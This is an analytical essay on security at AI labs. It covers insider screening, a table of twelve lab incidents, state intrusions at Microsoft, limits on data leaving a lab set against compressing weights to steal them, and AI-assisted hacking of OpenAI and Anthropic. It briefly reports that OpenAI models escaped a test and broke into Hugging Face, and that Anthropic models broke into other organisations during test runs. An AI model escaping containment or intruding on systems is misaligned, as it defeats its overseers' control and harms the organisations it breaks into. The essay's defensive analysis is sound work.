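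RAND's researchers sensibly put whistleblower protection at ISL2, one level before the monitoring software. The protection would be stronger if the people who receive complaints were independent of the team that investigates leaks, and if that team couldn't read the complaints. The lab would also benefit, since employees who feel safe reporting a bad access rule may do so before anyone exploits it.

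Suspicion can also fall on people because of where they were born. William Pernik, one of Alfozan's lawyers, told The National (*OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*, 2026) that his client's birthplace seemed to have attracted the most attention, and that "Where someone was born is not evidence of anything". The Justice Department began its headline with "Saudi National". The arguments over bail were more specific. *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, by Metz and Mekelburg, describes one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia and a consulate's offer to pay his whole bond. His lawyers pointed out that he had been a permanent resident since 2020 and was close to becoming a citizen.

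Nationality is also a poor filter. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 employees come from a country whose nationals are five times as likely as their colleagues to be recruited. A lab that watches only those 200 will miss about 64% of recruited employees on average, and it will give all 200 a reason to leave even though more than 99% of them have done nothing wrong.

Foreign governments can put pressure on people whose families live within their reach, so a lab can't ignore foreign ties altogether. It can ask everyone the same questions about outside jobs, investments and approaches from officials, and help anyone who reports a threat. A lab could have looked for all the warning signs in Ding's case without knowing his nationality: uploads to a personal account, an undisclosed role at another company and the use of his badge while he was abroad.

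## What the known security incidents at AI labs show

Advocates of each priority can point to an incident at a lab, so a single case does little to show which priority is right. The table below lists twelve incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which someone without permission reached, or could easily have reached, something an AI developer meant to restrict. The developers include Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek as well as the labs discussed so far.

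The table leaves out insiders whom prosecutors have charged, such as Linwei Ding at Google, and attacks by AI agents. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a library of AI models (The Irish Times, *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue*, 2026).

"Configuration" means the lab itself made a settings or publishing mistake. "Supplier" means entry was through another organisation's product or service, and "access" means someone with authorised access shared or misused it. The capacity column covers the whole operation, including any earlier attack on a supplier.

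| Incident | Type | Lapse | Capacity needed | Asset reached | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Access | Meta sent the weights to approved researchers, and someone posted them | Almost none | Weights of a model meant for researchers | The public, once the files were online |
| OpenAI's messaging system, early 2023 | Unknown | Not public | Unknown | Staff discussions of AI technology | OpenAI, by April 2023 |
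| Microsoft's AI research storage, June 2023 | Configuration | A link in public code opened far more storage than intended | Almost none | 38 terabytes, including backups of two employees' computers | Wiz, a cloud security company |
| Mistral model, January 2024 | Access | An early customer's employee posted it | Almost none | Weights of an older model | The public, once the files were online |
| DeepSeek database, January 2025 | Configuration | No password on a database open to the internet | Almost none | Chat records and access keys | Wiz |
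| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Supplier | An intruder got into OpenAI's analytics supplier | Low to moderate | Names and email addresses of OpenAI's business and developer customers | Mixpanel |
| Copying of Claude, reported February 2026 | Extraction | Account checks let in thousands of fake customers | Moderate: money, many accounts, the means to train a model | The model's abilities, through its answers | Anthropic |
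| Anthropic's content system, March 2026 | Configuration | Unpublished files were open to the public | Almost none | Details of the unreleased Mythos model | Outside researchers and Fortune |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Configuration | A public release contained the source code | Almost none | Code of Anthropic's coding application | An outside developer |
| Axios package, March 2026 | Configuration | An OpenAI job accepted brand-new software automatically | Moderate | Certificate for signing Mac apps, probably not taken | OpenAI |
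| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Access | A contractor's access, and a location outsiders could guess | Low, with inside help | Use of the model, but not its weights | An outsider, who tipped off Anthropic |
| TanStack package, May 2026 | Supplier | Two employees' devices lacked new protections | Moderate | Login credentials and signing keys | OpenAI |

The evidence is stronger for some incidents than for others. OpenAI published its own accounts of the Mixpanel, Axios and TanStack incidents, and Mistral's chief executive acknowledged the leak of his company's model. Anyone could download the LLaMA files and check them. The evidence is weakest for the intrusion into OpenAI's messaging system. The New York Times revealed it in July 2024, and *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of models that labs use internally, still says only that a hacker "reportedly" got in. How the hacker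 did so isn't public, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it was an ordinary failure.

### Two poisoned packages at OpenAI

Much of a lab's software depends on free packages that strangers maintain. Axios, a package for sending web requests, is one of the most popular. In March 2026 attackers took over its maintainer's account on npm, the public registry where developers download it, and published two malicious versions. According to The Hacker News (2026), each version installed a second package that put a backdoor on Windows, macOS and Linux machines.

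On 31 March an automated job at OpenAI downloaded one of these versions and ran it. The job had access to the certificate used to sign OpenAI's Mac applications. Signing adds a cryptographic mark that shows which developer a program comes from. An attacker with a copy of the certificate could have made malware look like the ChatGPT desktop app, although Apple's separate approval step would have given some protection. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the certificate probably didn't leave the company, partly because of the order in which the job loaded the certificate and ran the malicious code. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway, and Mac users had to update their apps.

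OpenAI said the root cause was a misconfiguration. The job identified a component by a floating tag, which its owner can move to a different version at any time. It should have used a commit hash, which identifies one exact version. The job also had no minimum release age, a setting that blocks packages published too recently. Other users often notice a malicious package soon after it appears, so waiting even a few days avoids many of these attacks.

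The attacker in this case may have been quite capable. Google attributed the hijacking to a North Korean group it calls UNC1069. *OpenAI confirms limited exposure tied to Axios npm breach* (Çıtak, 2026) describes the group as financially motivated, so the North Korean link doesn't make this a case of espionage. Someone compiling statistics could reasonably file the incident under wrong settings, suppliers or state-linked hackers. The table lists it under configuration because OpenAI controlled the setting but not the maintainer's account. OpenAI may not have been a particular target, since the poisoned versions were available to anyone who used Axios.

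A similar attack got further in May. A group called TeamPCP poisoned 84 versions of TanStack, another npm package, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack*. The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices and, from there, some of the internal code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers took a limited number of credentials from the repositories, but no other information or code. The company found no sign that anyone had used the credentials.

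The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's products, so the company had to replace certificates again. Keeping a certificate in a code repository lets everyone who can read the code copy it. The new package settings would have stopped this malware, but moving the certificates out of the repositories would also have limited what any other intruder on those two devices could reach.

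After the Axios attack, OpenAI sped up the introduction of minimum release ages and checks on where packages come from. It was still adding these controls in stages when the TanStack attack happened, and they had not yet reached the two devices, which would otherwise have refused the download. OpenAI published its account of the TanStack attack 43 days after the Axios download, the same as Verizon's figure for median patching time. The comparison is loose, but OpenAI doesn't look unusually slow.

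A lab that can't protect every device at once can start with those that have access to signing keys or weights. OpenAI doesn't explain how it ordered its own rollout, so it's unclear whether a different order would have protected these two employees.

### A contractor's route to Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software flaws to release widely. A handful of members of a private Discord group got access on the day of the announcement. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of how they did it.

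One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic and already had some access, but the group still needed to find the model, Mythos Preview. Hackers had earlier taken data from Mercor, a start-up that helps AI companies train models, and the leaked data revealed some of Anthropic's past practices. The group used these to guess where the model would be. Each step was fairly easy on its own, and the guess relied on a breach at a different company.

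The group then kept using the model, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. The Next Web reported that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond a supplier's environment.

Anthropic's August risk report probably describes the same incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an outside tip in April led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model. The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview. The model, the month and the use of contractors all match Bloomberg's report. But a flaw that yields a key isn't quite the same as a guessed location, and The Next Web doesn't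 connect the two accounts. If they were separate incidents, the table should include another access failure.

Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of receiving the tip, but had taken far longer to discover it. A faster response would therefore have barely shortened the contractors' access to the model, whereas an alert for a key used outside its assigned project might have shortened it considerably.

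The contractors could send questions to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic says that nobody took its weights or reached its core networks. They lost access when the company closed the route. With a copy of the weights, they could have kept using the model indefinitely. This is some evidence that separating the use of a model from the storage of its weights limits the damage when ordinary access controls fail, although these contractors may never have tried to get the weights.

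David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that an outsider getting in "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Even a small risk per person adds up across a group that large. If 4,000 people can use a model and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is 98%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model. The only evidence he offered was how easily a Discord group had got in, which shows at most that a state could have done the same.

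### What the count can support

Five of the twelve incidents are configuration failures, three are access failures and two came through suppliers. The other two are the copying of Claude and the messaging intrusion. This ranking depends heavily on how the incidents are classified. The Axios attack and the contractors' access to Mythos Preview could both count as supplier failures. If they did, suppliers and configuration would tie at four each and access would drop to two. A difference of one or two cases is too small a basis for a lab to choose between fixing its settings and checking its suppliers.

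Ten of the twelve incidents meet the definition of an operational failure, if taking over a package maintainer's account counts as requiring only ordinary skill. Six required almost no capacity from the attacker. The route is known for eleven incidents, none of which is known to have required a zero-day against the lab. These failures happened at rich companies with professional security teams, so a lab can't assume that money and a security team will prevent them.

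The known harm from most of these ten incidents is modest. Anthropic lost control of an announcement, OpenAI replaced certificates, and Microsoft and DeepSeek closed openings that outside researchers had reported to them. Nobody has shown that the Discord group used Mythos Preview to attack anyone. The Mixpanel leak did real harm to the customers whose details it exposed, because it made them easier targets for phishing. None of the ten incidents is known to have made a lab lose its technical lead.

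The most valuable losses may be in the other two rows. The intruder in OpenAI's messaging system could read discussions of how the company's technology worked, and one good idea from them may be worth more to a competitor than many folders of workplace files. The companies that allegedly copied Claude wanted its abilities for their own products. A count of rows or breaches gives each of these incidents the same weight as a misplaced draft.

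However, several of the ordinary failures were close calls. An attacker with a signing certificate could have put malware on many customers' computers, and a group with worse intentions could have used Mythos Preview to look for flaws. Small mistakes let outsiders get close to important assets, and the harm stayed low partly because of who they were and what they chose to do, which a lab shouldn't count on next time.

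The count can't give a rate either, because nobody knows how many attacks labs blocked or failed to notice. None of the eleven incidents with a known route was an advanced attack, but even if those eleven were a random sample, advanced attacks could make up nearly a quarter of all incidents. If the true share were 24%, a random sample of eleven would contain no advanced attacks about 5% of the time. The sample is also far from random, because it includes only incidents that people noticed and made public.

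### Leaked, copied and stolen weights

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with nominees from more than 30 countries, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The table lists two sets of weights that leaked before then, which seems at first to conflict with this finding.

Meta sent LLaMA to researchers outside the company, and within about a week somebody shared the files publicly. Mistral gave its model to early customers, and an employee of one of them posted it. Both models were leaked by people who had copies, or people close to them, without anyone breaking into the developer's systems, so stricter network security wouldn't have helped.

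A leaked weights file can be misused as easily as a stolen one. But the leaks are poor evidence of how secure weights are when a lab keeps them to itself, because Meta and Mistral had accepted some risk by handing the files out. Mistral said its model was an old one that it had distributed quite openly. The leaks show only that once a partner holds the weights, the developer relies on that partner's staff and security as well as its own.

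The 2026 incidents in the table don't change the finding. OpenAI says the Axios and TanStack attackers did not get its intellectual property, and Anthropic says the contractors did not take weights. These are the companies' own statements, though OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm after both attacks, and Anthropic learned about the contractors from an outside tip.

Rivals can get much of a model's value without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. Labs do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival without permission can open many accounts, ask questions that draw out the abilities it wants, and save the answers as training data. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges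 with Claude.

That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could produce. To spot such a campaign, a lab has to find what the accounts have in common, such as payment details, timing or unusually similar questions. A cap on outgoing data would not stop it, because the data being taken are the same answers the lab sells to its customers.

By September the accusation was broader. Three US security agencies, the NSA, FBI and CISA, said that six China-based companies had run large campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic again named Moonshot and DeepSeek that month. The agencies' support makes the claim harder to dismiss as one company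 complaining about its competitors. It is still an accusation, and a company's being based in China doesn't show that it acts for the state.

A company that copies a model this way does hardly any hacking, like the hypothetical rival who recruits an engineer. It also gains less than it would by stealing the weights. It still needs a model to train, chips and the skill to train it, and the result may lack abilities that the original model's answers didn't reveal. But a lab that puts all its effort into guarding the weights would leave this route open.

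### Who notices and who tells

Outsiders were the first to notice seven of the twelve incidents. They found an open database, files on a public website, source code in a release, or unauthorized people using a model. Outsiders are good at finding this sort of thing because some researchers search the internet for it, but they can't search a lab's internal network for a spy who logged in with a valid password and copied a document.

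Ordinary attackers also draw attention to themselves. Whoever posted LLaMA wanted people to download it, and the Discord group demonstrated its access to a journalist. An intelligence service would have every reason to stay hidden, which fits what national-security experts told RAND about state attacks staying secret.

An example with invented figures shows how much uneven disclosure could distort the record. Suppose half of all ordinary failures become public but only one in 50 advanced attacks does. If labs suffered equal numbers of each, the public would see 25 ordinary failures for every advanced attack, and a list of eleven incidents would contain no advanced attacks about 65% of the time. If advanced attacks made up only 5% of the true total, such a list would contain none about 98% of the time. A list with no advanced attacks is therefore only one and a half times as likely when they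 are rare as when they are half of all incidents, so it is weak evidence for deciding between the two cases.

Labs can miss serious incidents even when they look for them. In 2026, Anthropic reviewed records of about 141,000 test runs and reported three in which its models had broken into other organisations. A member of the US Congress asked whether the company could confirm that these were the only ones (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Anthropic later disclosed another, from January, that its first scan had missed.

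In another incident, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests did not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so nobody reviewed the requests that should have been flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but The Next Web quotes the company's conclusion that there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". If the log of who reads the model weights failed in the same way, a lab might have no other record to search.

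A company that discovers an incident may decide not to make it public. OpenAI told its staff about the messaging intrusion in April 2023, and the public learned of it from a newspaper 15 months later. Privacy laws in many places require companies to tell people when their personal data leaks, but few laws require a company to disclose that somebody read its research discussions. The public record is therefore likely to include more thefts of personal data than of research ideas, even if both are equally common.

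Willingness to disclose also varies between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic account for eight of the twelve rows, four each. Google DeepMind and xAI have none. They may have better security, or they may have said less, and the table can't show which. The Ding case became public because prosecutors brought it to court. Ranking companies by these rows would punish those that publish the most about their own mistakes and give the others a reason to stay quiet.

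Commentators have to take some of this on trust. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised Anthropic for revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, and found the report moderately reassuring, assuming the company hadn't left out the worst. That assumption may well be right, but a company can only disclose what it has detected, so even complete honesty wouldn't remove the bias.

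There is also reason to think a capable state could break into AI labs. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, relays a Financial Times report from December 2026 that security reviews put both companies at or below RAND's third level, which isn't meant to stop states. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the rating came from two unnamed people and that Reuters couldn't verify it. But the rating is consistent with Anthropic's acknowledgement in August that its protections were not sufficient against state hackers using advanced methods. Anthropic also said it believed no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

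A low security rating makes the lack of a known theft less reassuring, though it isn't evidence that one took place. A lab that can't reliably keep a state out may not reliably notice when one gets in, so it could honestly report that it knows of no theft even after its weights had been stolen.

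## How far basic controls stop advanced attackers

A lab that can't yet keep state hackers out still has to decide how much its ordinary security work helps towards that goal. Some people think multi-factor authentication, prompt patching and tight permissions are the first stage of defence against states, because state hackers start by exploiting the same weaknesses as other attackers. Others think defence against states is a different job, because a state that finds the easy routes closed can switch to ones that passwords and patches don't affect. Enough is known about several state operations to test both views.

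### States that used ordinary lapses

In 2016 Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, gave a public talk called *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*. Government Technology's *NSA's Hacker in Chief Offers Cyberprotection Advice* reports that he said government hackers were more likely to send a deceptive email or exploit a badly written website than to use a zero-day. He said many people think states rely on zero-days, when "there are so many more vectors that are easier, less risky".

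Joyce knew how such units work, but he chose what to reveal. Schneier wrote in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense* that the most important question was why the NSA had put Joyce on stage. An agency that uses zero-days might want defenders to worry about something else, although it might equally want American companies to be harder to hack. Two later intrusions at Microsoft are better evidence than his talk.

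In late November 2023, a group that the American and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, began guessing passwords at Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024), the group tried a few likely passwords on a limited number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid lockouts. It got into an old test account that had no multi-factor authentication. From there it took over an old test application that still had high privileges in the corporate network, and used it to open mailboxes.

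Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began. By then the group had taken emails from senior leaders and cybersecurity and legal staff. That month, Microsoft said it had no evidence that the group had accessed source code. In March, it reported that the group had used secrets from the stolen emails to get into some code repositories and internal systems.

Two basic controls, multi-factor authentication on the test account and a review of the test application's permissions, could have changed the outcome. Microsoft says its current policy would require multi-factor authentication on such an account. IT Brew's *Microsoft’s latest compromise may have been easily avoidable* (2024) quotes Alex Stamos of SentinelOne, a rival security vendor, who said Microsoft had not enforced its own policies on certain systems.

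The other intrusion is harder to classify. In May and June 2023, a group linked to China read the email of more than 500 people and 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which marks login tokens as genuine, so it could forge its own. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred".

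Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced keys of this type by hand until 2021, when they stopped altogether after the process led to a major outage. They had no automatic alerts about the age of active keys. The Board found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.

But the group also needed to exploit a previously unknown flaw to open business and government mailboxes with the neglected key, which was meant for consumer accounts. No one outside the group seems to know how it got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a secret quantum computer, but had not found the answer when the Board reported.

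The Board's verdict is therefore most convincing about the use of the key. If Microsoft had properly retired the 2016 key, the forged tokens would have failed no matter how the group had obtained it. But basic practice might not have prevented the theft, and a group that could steal that key might have been able to steal its replacement. Joyce (2024) says in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he served on the Board, so its verdict isn't entirely independent of his earlier views.

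Logging did work against this group: the State Department noticed the intrusion through an alert its staff had written, using a log that Microsoft included only in a more expensive licence. After Microsoft cancelled the key, the group almost immediately tried to get back in by phishing. This supports the objection that state attackers switch routes, but here the new route was one that ordinary controls address.

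### Operations that basic practice would not have stopped

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged uranium-enrichment machines in Iran. It used several zero-days, so patching could not have protected the plant. The target network had no internet connection, but RAND cites a report that the malware got in through suppliers the attackers had hacked first. Its purpose was sabotage, so limiting outgoing data would not have helped either.

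In 2020, customers of SolarWinds, which makes network management software, installed updates that contained a hidden backdoor. The updates came from SolarWinds and carried its real signature, so prompt patching helped the attackers. Waiting a few days to install updates would have kept out the poisoned packages at OpenAI, but it would not have helped here because the backdoor went unnoticed for months. A customer could still have limited the damage by letting the server that ran the software contact only a short list of addresses.

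TechTarget's *Microsoft*, an article on the password attack, notes that the same group carried out the SolarWinds operation. The group could hide a backdoor in another company's updates, but it was still willing to guess passwords. Better login checks would have blocked that easy route in 2023, but the group would still have been capable of attacks like SolarWinds.

RAND thought criminals or insiders could use 30 of the 38 routes to model weights it identified. A lab that closed all 30 would still be vulnerable to a state, which needs only one of the other eight. RAND also warns that investing more against one category of attack, such as malicious code, doesn't compensate for a gap in another, such as physical access or bribery.

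A state's attacks may also be cheaper than they look. Defenders often estimate the price of an attack, for example $500,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. RAND points out that states develop such tools in advance and use them repeatedly. If a state spends $5 million on a tool and uses it in 50 operations, the average is $100,000 per operation. But once the state has the tool, attacking one more company adds little expense beyond staff time, though it also risks exposure.

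This weakens the argument that a lab gains a lot by forcing a state to use a zero-day. The state loses the exploit only if somebody notices the attack and the vendor fixes the flaw. A lab that keeps good logs and checks them is therefore more likely to deprive the state of the exploit than one that only makes entry harder.

An intruder who gets in with a zero-day still has work to do after entry. In Schneier's summary of Joyce's talk, an intrusion has six phases: reconnaissance, initial entry, establishing a lasting foothold, installing tools, moving through the network, and collecting and removing data. Network segmentation, tight permissions and logs can all hinder the later phases, even if nothing could have prevented the entry.

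### Limits on outgoing data

Limits on outgoing data slow the last phase of an attack because model weights are so large. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes, and the limit leaves enough spare capacity for a thief to send out one gigabyte a day. Copying the model would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. If the thief can compress it tenfold, copying would take 200 days.

RAND suggests stricter limits. At its third security level, one option lets researchers run any code on the weights, but only in an environment that releases less than 1% of the weights' size per year. At the fourth level, hardware limits total transfers over all connections to about 5% of the weights' size per year. RAND advises labs to assume that the useful size of a model is at most a tenth of its size in memory, because less precise copies still work fairly well and even part of a model may be dangerous.

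| Limit on a two-terabyte model | Full size | Ten times smaller | A hundred times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a day | 5.5 years | 200 days | 20 days |
| 5% of its size a year | 20 years | 2 years | 73 days |
| 1% of its size a year | 100 years | 10 years | 1 year |

The limit has to cover all accounts together. RAND gives the example of a monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher, for at most 50 accounts. Copying two terabytes would take more than 160 years through one account, but only 40 months through 50, or four months with tenfold compression.

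Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that assuming tenfold compression may be too optimistic for the defender. They conclude that a thief could compress a model 16 to 100 times with little loss, which would cut the time for a theft from months to days. Their best result is for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards. Its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 56.5% to 54.9% after what they describe as 16-fold compression.

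The results for larger models are less convincing. Compressing a 7-billion-parameter model roughly tenfold cut its score from 70.5% to 48.5% on a test where guessing scores about 25%. The researchers did much less to restore this model's performance, so the result isn't directly comparable with the smaller model's. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might compress 160-fold, but they didn't fully evaluate the compressed version. None of these experiments shows how well a compressed frontier model would write software or do research. Even so, a lab would be unwise to choose a limit that fails if compression improves slightly.

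A limit only delays a thief, so its value depends on the chance that someone notices the theft. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection per day. At that rate, a thief who needs 2,000 days has a 14% chance of finishing unnoticed. Tenfold compression cuts the time to 200 days and raises that chance to 82%. In this model, if the lab raises the daily chance of detection to 1%, the chance of finishing a 200-day theft unnoticed falls to 13%, which roughly cancels out the effect of compression.

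For servers that answer customers, the lowest workable limit on outgoing data depends on what they send. Brown and colleagues estimate that an average user of a text-only service receives about 30 kilobytes a day. Adding images, voice and half an hour of video raises that to more than a gigabyte. They suggest separating the servers that hold a language model's weights from those that send out the finished media, and limiting the traffic between them.

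RAND's experts disagreed strongly about limits on output. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups could be right if they had different systems in mind.

Brown and colleagues also tested three changes to the weights themselves:

- **Making the weights harder to compress** added 3% to 10% to the cost of compression. If that lengthens the theft by the same proportion, 200 days becomes at most 220.
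- **Changing the stored weights regularly**, without changing how the model behaves, means that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers found a way round this for a single layer of a model, though recovering a whole model looked much harder.
- **Adding a forensic watermark** hides a record of the time and place in each copy, so that the lab can trace where a stolen copy came from. It is cheap and survived further training, but the researchers didn't test it against deliberate removal.

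They consider the watermark the most promising of the three. It could help if a criminal sells the weights or an employee posts them online, because the lab could then examine the copy. An intelligence service would probably keep its copy secret, so the lab might never get to examine it.

Limits on outgoing data also don't stop physical theft. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief can't enter the building, but two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive.

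### Shared and separate measures

Some security measures help against almost every attacker. Others mainly stop criminals and opportunists, and some are only necessary if a lab wants to withstand attacks by a state.

| Measure | Against ordinary attackers | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Second login checks | Strong | Close a route that the SVR used, but don't stop zero-days |
| Removing old accounts, keys and permissions | Strong | Strong. Could have blocked or limited both Microsoft intrusions |
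| Patching | Strong | Partial. Closes known flaws only |
| Segmentation, and logs that staff check | Strong | Useful even after a zero-day, and may expose the attacker's tools |
| Limits on outgoing data | Protect weights | Protect weights if the limits are low and staff monitor them |
| Lockouts and lists of suspicious internet addresses | Useful | Weak. The SVR guessed slowly and used ordinary home connections |
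| Short waits before installing new software | Useful when others soon report a problem | Weak against a backdoor that stays hidden for months |
| Forensic watermarks | Can trace a copy that surfaces | Little use if the copy stays secret |
| Encrypting weights while in use, in tamper-resistant hardware | More than most attacks call for | Important if the attacker controls the server |
| Isolated networks, shielded rooms and audited hardware | More than most attacks call for | Necessary against some of the state-only routes |
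| Screening for planted spies | Little use | Necessary, though a good spy may pass |

Basic practice is therefore the first stage of defence against a state that attacks over the network, but it does little against one that tampers with hardware or gets a spy hired. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked encryption of AI systems in use fourth among their top priorities and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth, and patching more servers would provide neither. Gekker and colleagues also say that labs face threats from states that no single company can deal with alone.

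A lab has to apply basic controls more completely to stop a state than to stop criminals. A criminal who finds most accounts protected may move on to another company, but an intelligence service that wants this particular company can keep looking for an unprotected account. If a lab has 10,000 accounts and requires second login checks on 99.9% of them, ten are still exposed. RAND wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers might already have the measures its lower security levels require, but a company can have a measure without applying it everywhere. In 2023, Microsoft had suitable policies but hadn't applied them to one old test account.

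## Whether AI agents erase the difference between ordinary and advanced attacks

A state can pay people to keep looking for an account that a lab forgot, and it employs specialists who can turn an obscure software flaw into a working attack. RAND sorts attackers into five classes on the assumption that most others can't do either, because skilled people are scarce and expensive. AI agents weaken that assumption. If a small group can rent the skill, a lab can no longer treat an attack as unlikely because it looks difficult.

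### How much skill an attacker can rent

In November 2025, Anthropic said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies. SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025) relays the company's claim that Claude made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded. The hackers had Claude collect usernames and passwords, then used the ones that worked. Stealing credentials is an ordinary kind of attack, and the AI mainly made it faster.

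Writing new attack code is harder, and models have improved at it quickly. In one trial described in *Security research & insights*, by Hacktron, a start-up that uses AI to look for software flaws, a researcher used Claude Opus to attack an outdated copy of Chrome inside the chat application Discord. The work took a week, $2,283 in fees and about 20 hours of human help. In a later comparison of newer models, the strongest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model to produce a complete attack on Chrome.

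The Discord trial shows more about patching than about zero-days, because that copy of Chrome was nine major versions behind. Companies typically take weeks to patch even the flaws that attackers are already using, so an attacker who needs a week and a few thousand dollars to build an attack still has plenty of time to use it.

Hacktron also gave five models the same working attack and asked them to use it on a new target. Two frontier models succeeded, and three open models, which anyone can download, failed. In a different trial, open models were catching up fast at finding flaws. These are small tests by a company that sells AI security testing. If they are roughly right, the models best at hacking are still mostly ones whose developers can refuse a request or close an account, which nobody can do when an attacker runs a model on their own machines.

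### Hacktron's way into OpenAI

Three Hacktron researchers broke into OpenAI in July 2026. On 23 July they found a bug in how Discourse, the outside software behind OpenAI's community forum, processed image files. They asked a special version of Claude Opus 4.8 for vetted security professionals to write an attack, but it failed. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day Claude had written a working attack, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*.

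On the forum's server, the researchers found the tokens that kept users logged in. Some belonged to OpenAI employees and also worked on ChatGPT. The researchers used these to get through Codex to the internal code repository, which they reached within 72 hours of starting, as Plumb reports. To prove they had access, they proposed a harmless change to a documentation file, then stopped. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of hearing about it and paid them $6,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*.

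Hacktron says it didn't study or download the source code. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of code changes and of information about private repositories. There is more disagreement over what was at risk. People familiar with OpenAI's systems described the repository to reporters as a large store of algorithmic secrets, which OpenAI disputes. Neither they nor OpenAI said it contained the model weights.

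Claude wrote only the attack on the forum software. People who find flaws for a living carried out the rest by hand. According to Inc. Russia, Hacktron's technology chief, Mohan Pedhapati, said he didn't consider his team comparable to China's state hackers, since it was only three people with Claude and Codex subscriptions. Inc. Russia also reports the view of Joshua Saxe, technology chief at Abundant Security, that until recently only a few thousand specialists could find such flaws.

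What three people with subscriptions did in two days may not show that AI moved anyone up a class of attacker. It would seem to be the work of a large criminal group if the flaw were a zero-day, since RAND's experts gave such groups a 4 out of 5 for finding and exploiting zero-days and lone professionals a 2. But Tom's Hardware describes the image-handling package as outdated, which suggests that a fixed version already existed, and RAND's experts gave lone professionals a 4 for exploiting flaws that have a patch.

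An ordinary configuration failure let the researchers get from the forum into ChatGPT. OpenAI has since narrowed what the forum's login tokens can do. If it had done so earlier, the same clever attack would have given the researchers control of only the forum.

### Cathedral and Anthropic's suppliers

In October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems while testing the company through a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Former employees of DOGE, the US government's short-lived cost-cutting office, founded Cathedral, which works on hacking and defence for the American government.

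TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's researchers tried for several days to break into Anthropic without success, and that AI agents then found a way in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours. According to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*, Anthropic says Cathedral spent those days on Anthropic's own software before turning to outside tools. If both accounts are right, Cathedral changed its method and its target at about the same time, so the 12 hours may reflect the suppliers' software as much as the agents. Playtech's *Agenții AI ai unui startup asociat lui Elon Musk* adds that there isn't enough technical detail to tell how much the agents did without people.

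Cathedral reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic says Cathedral reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, and that the exposed data included contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude.

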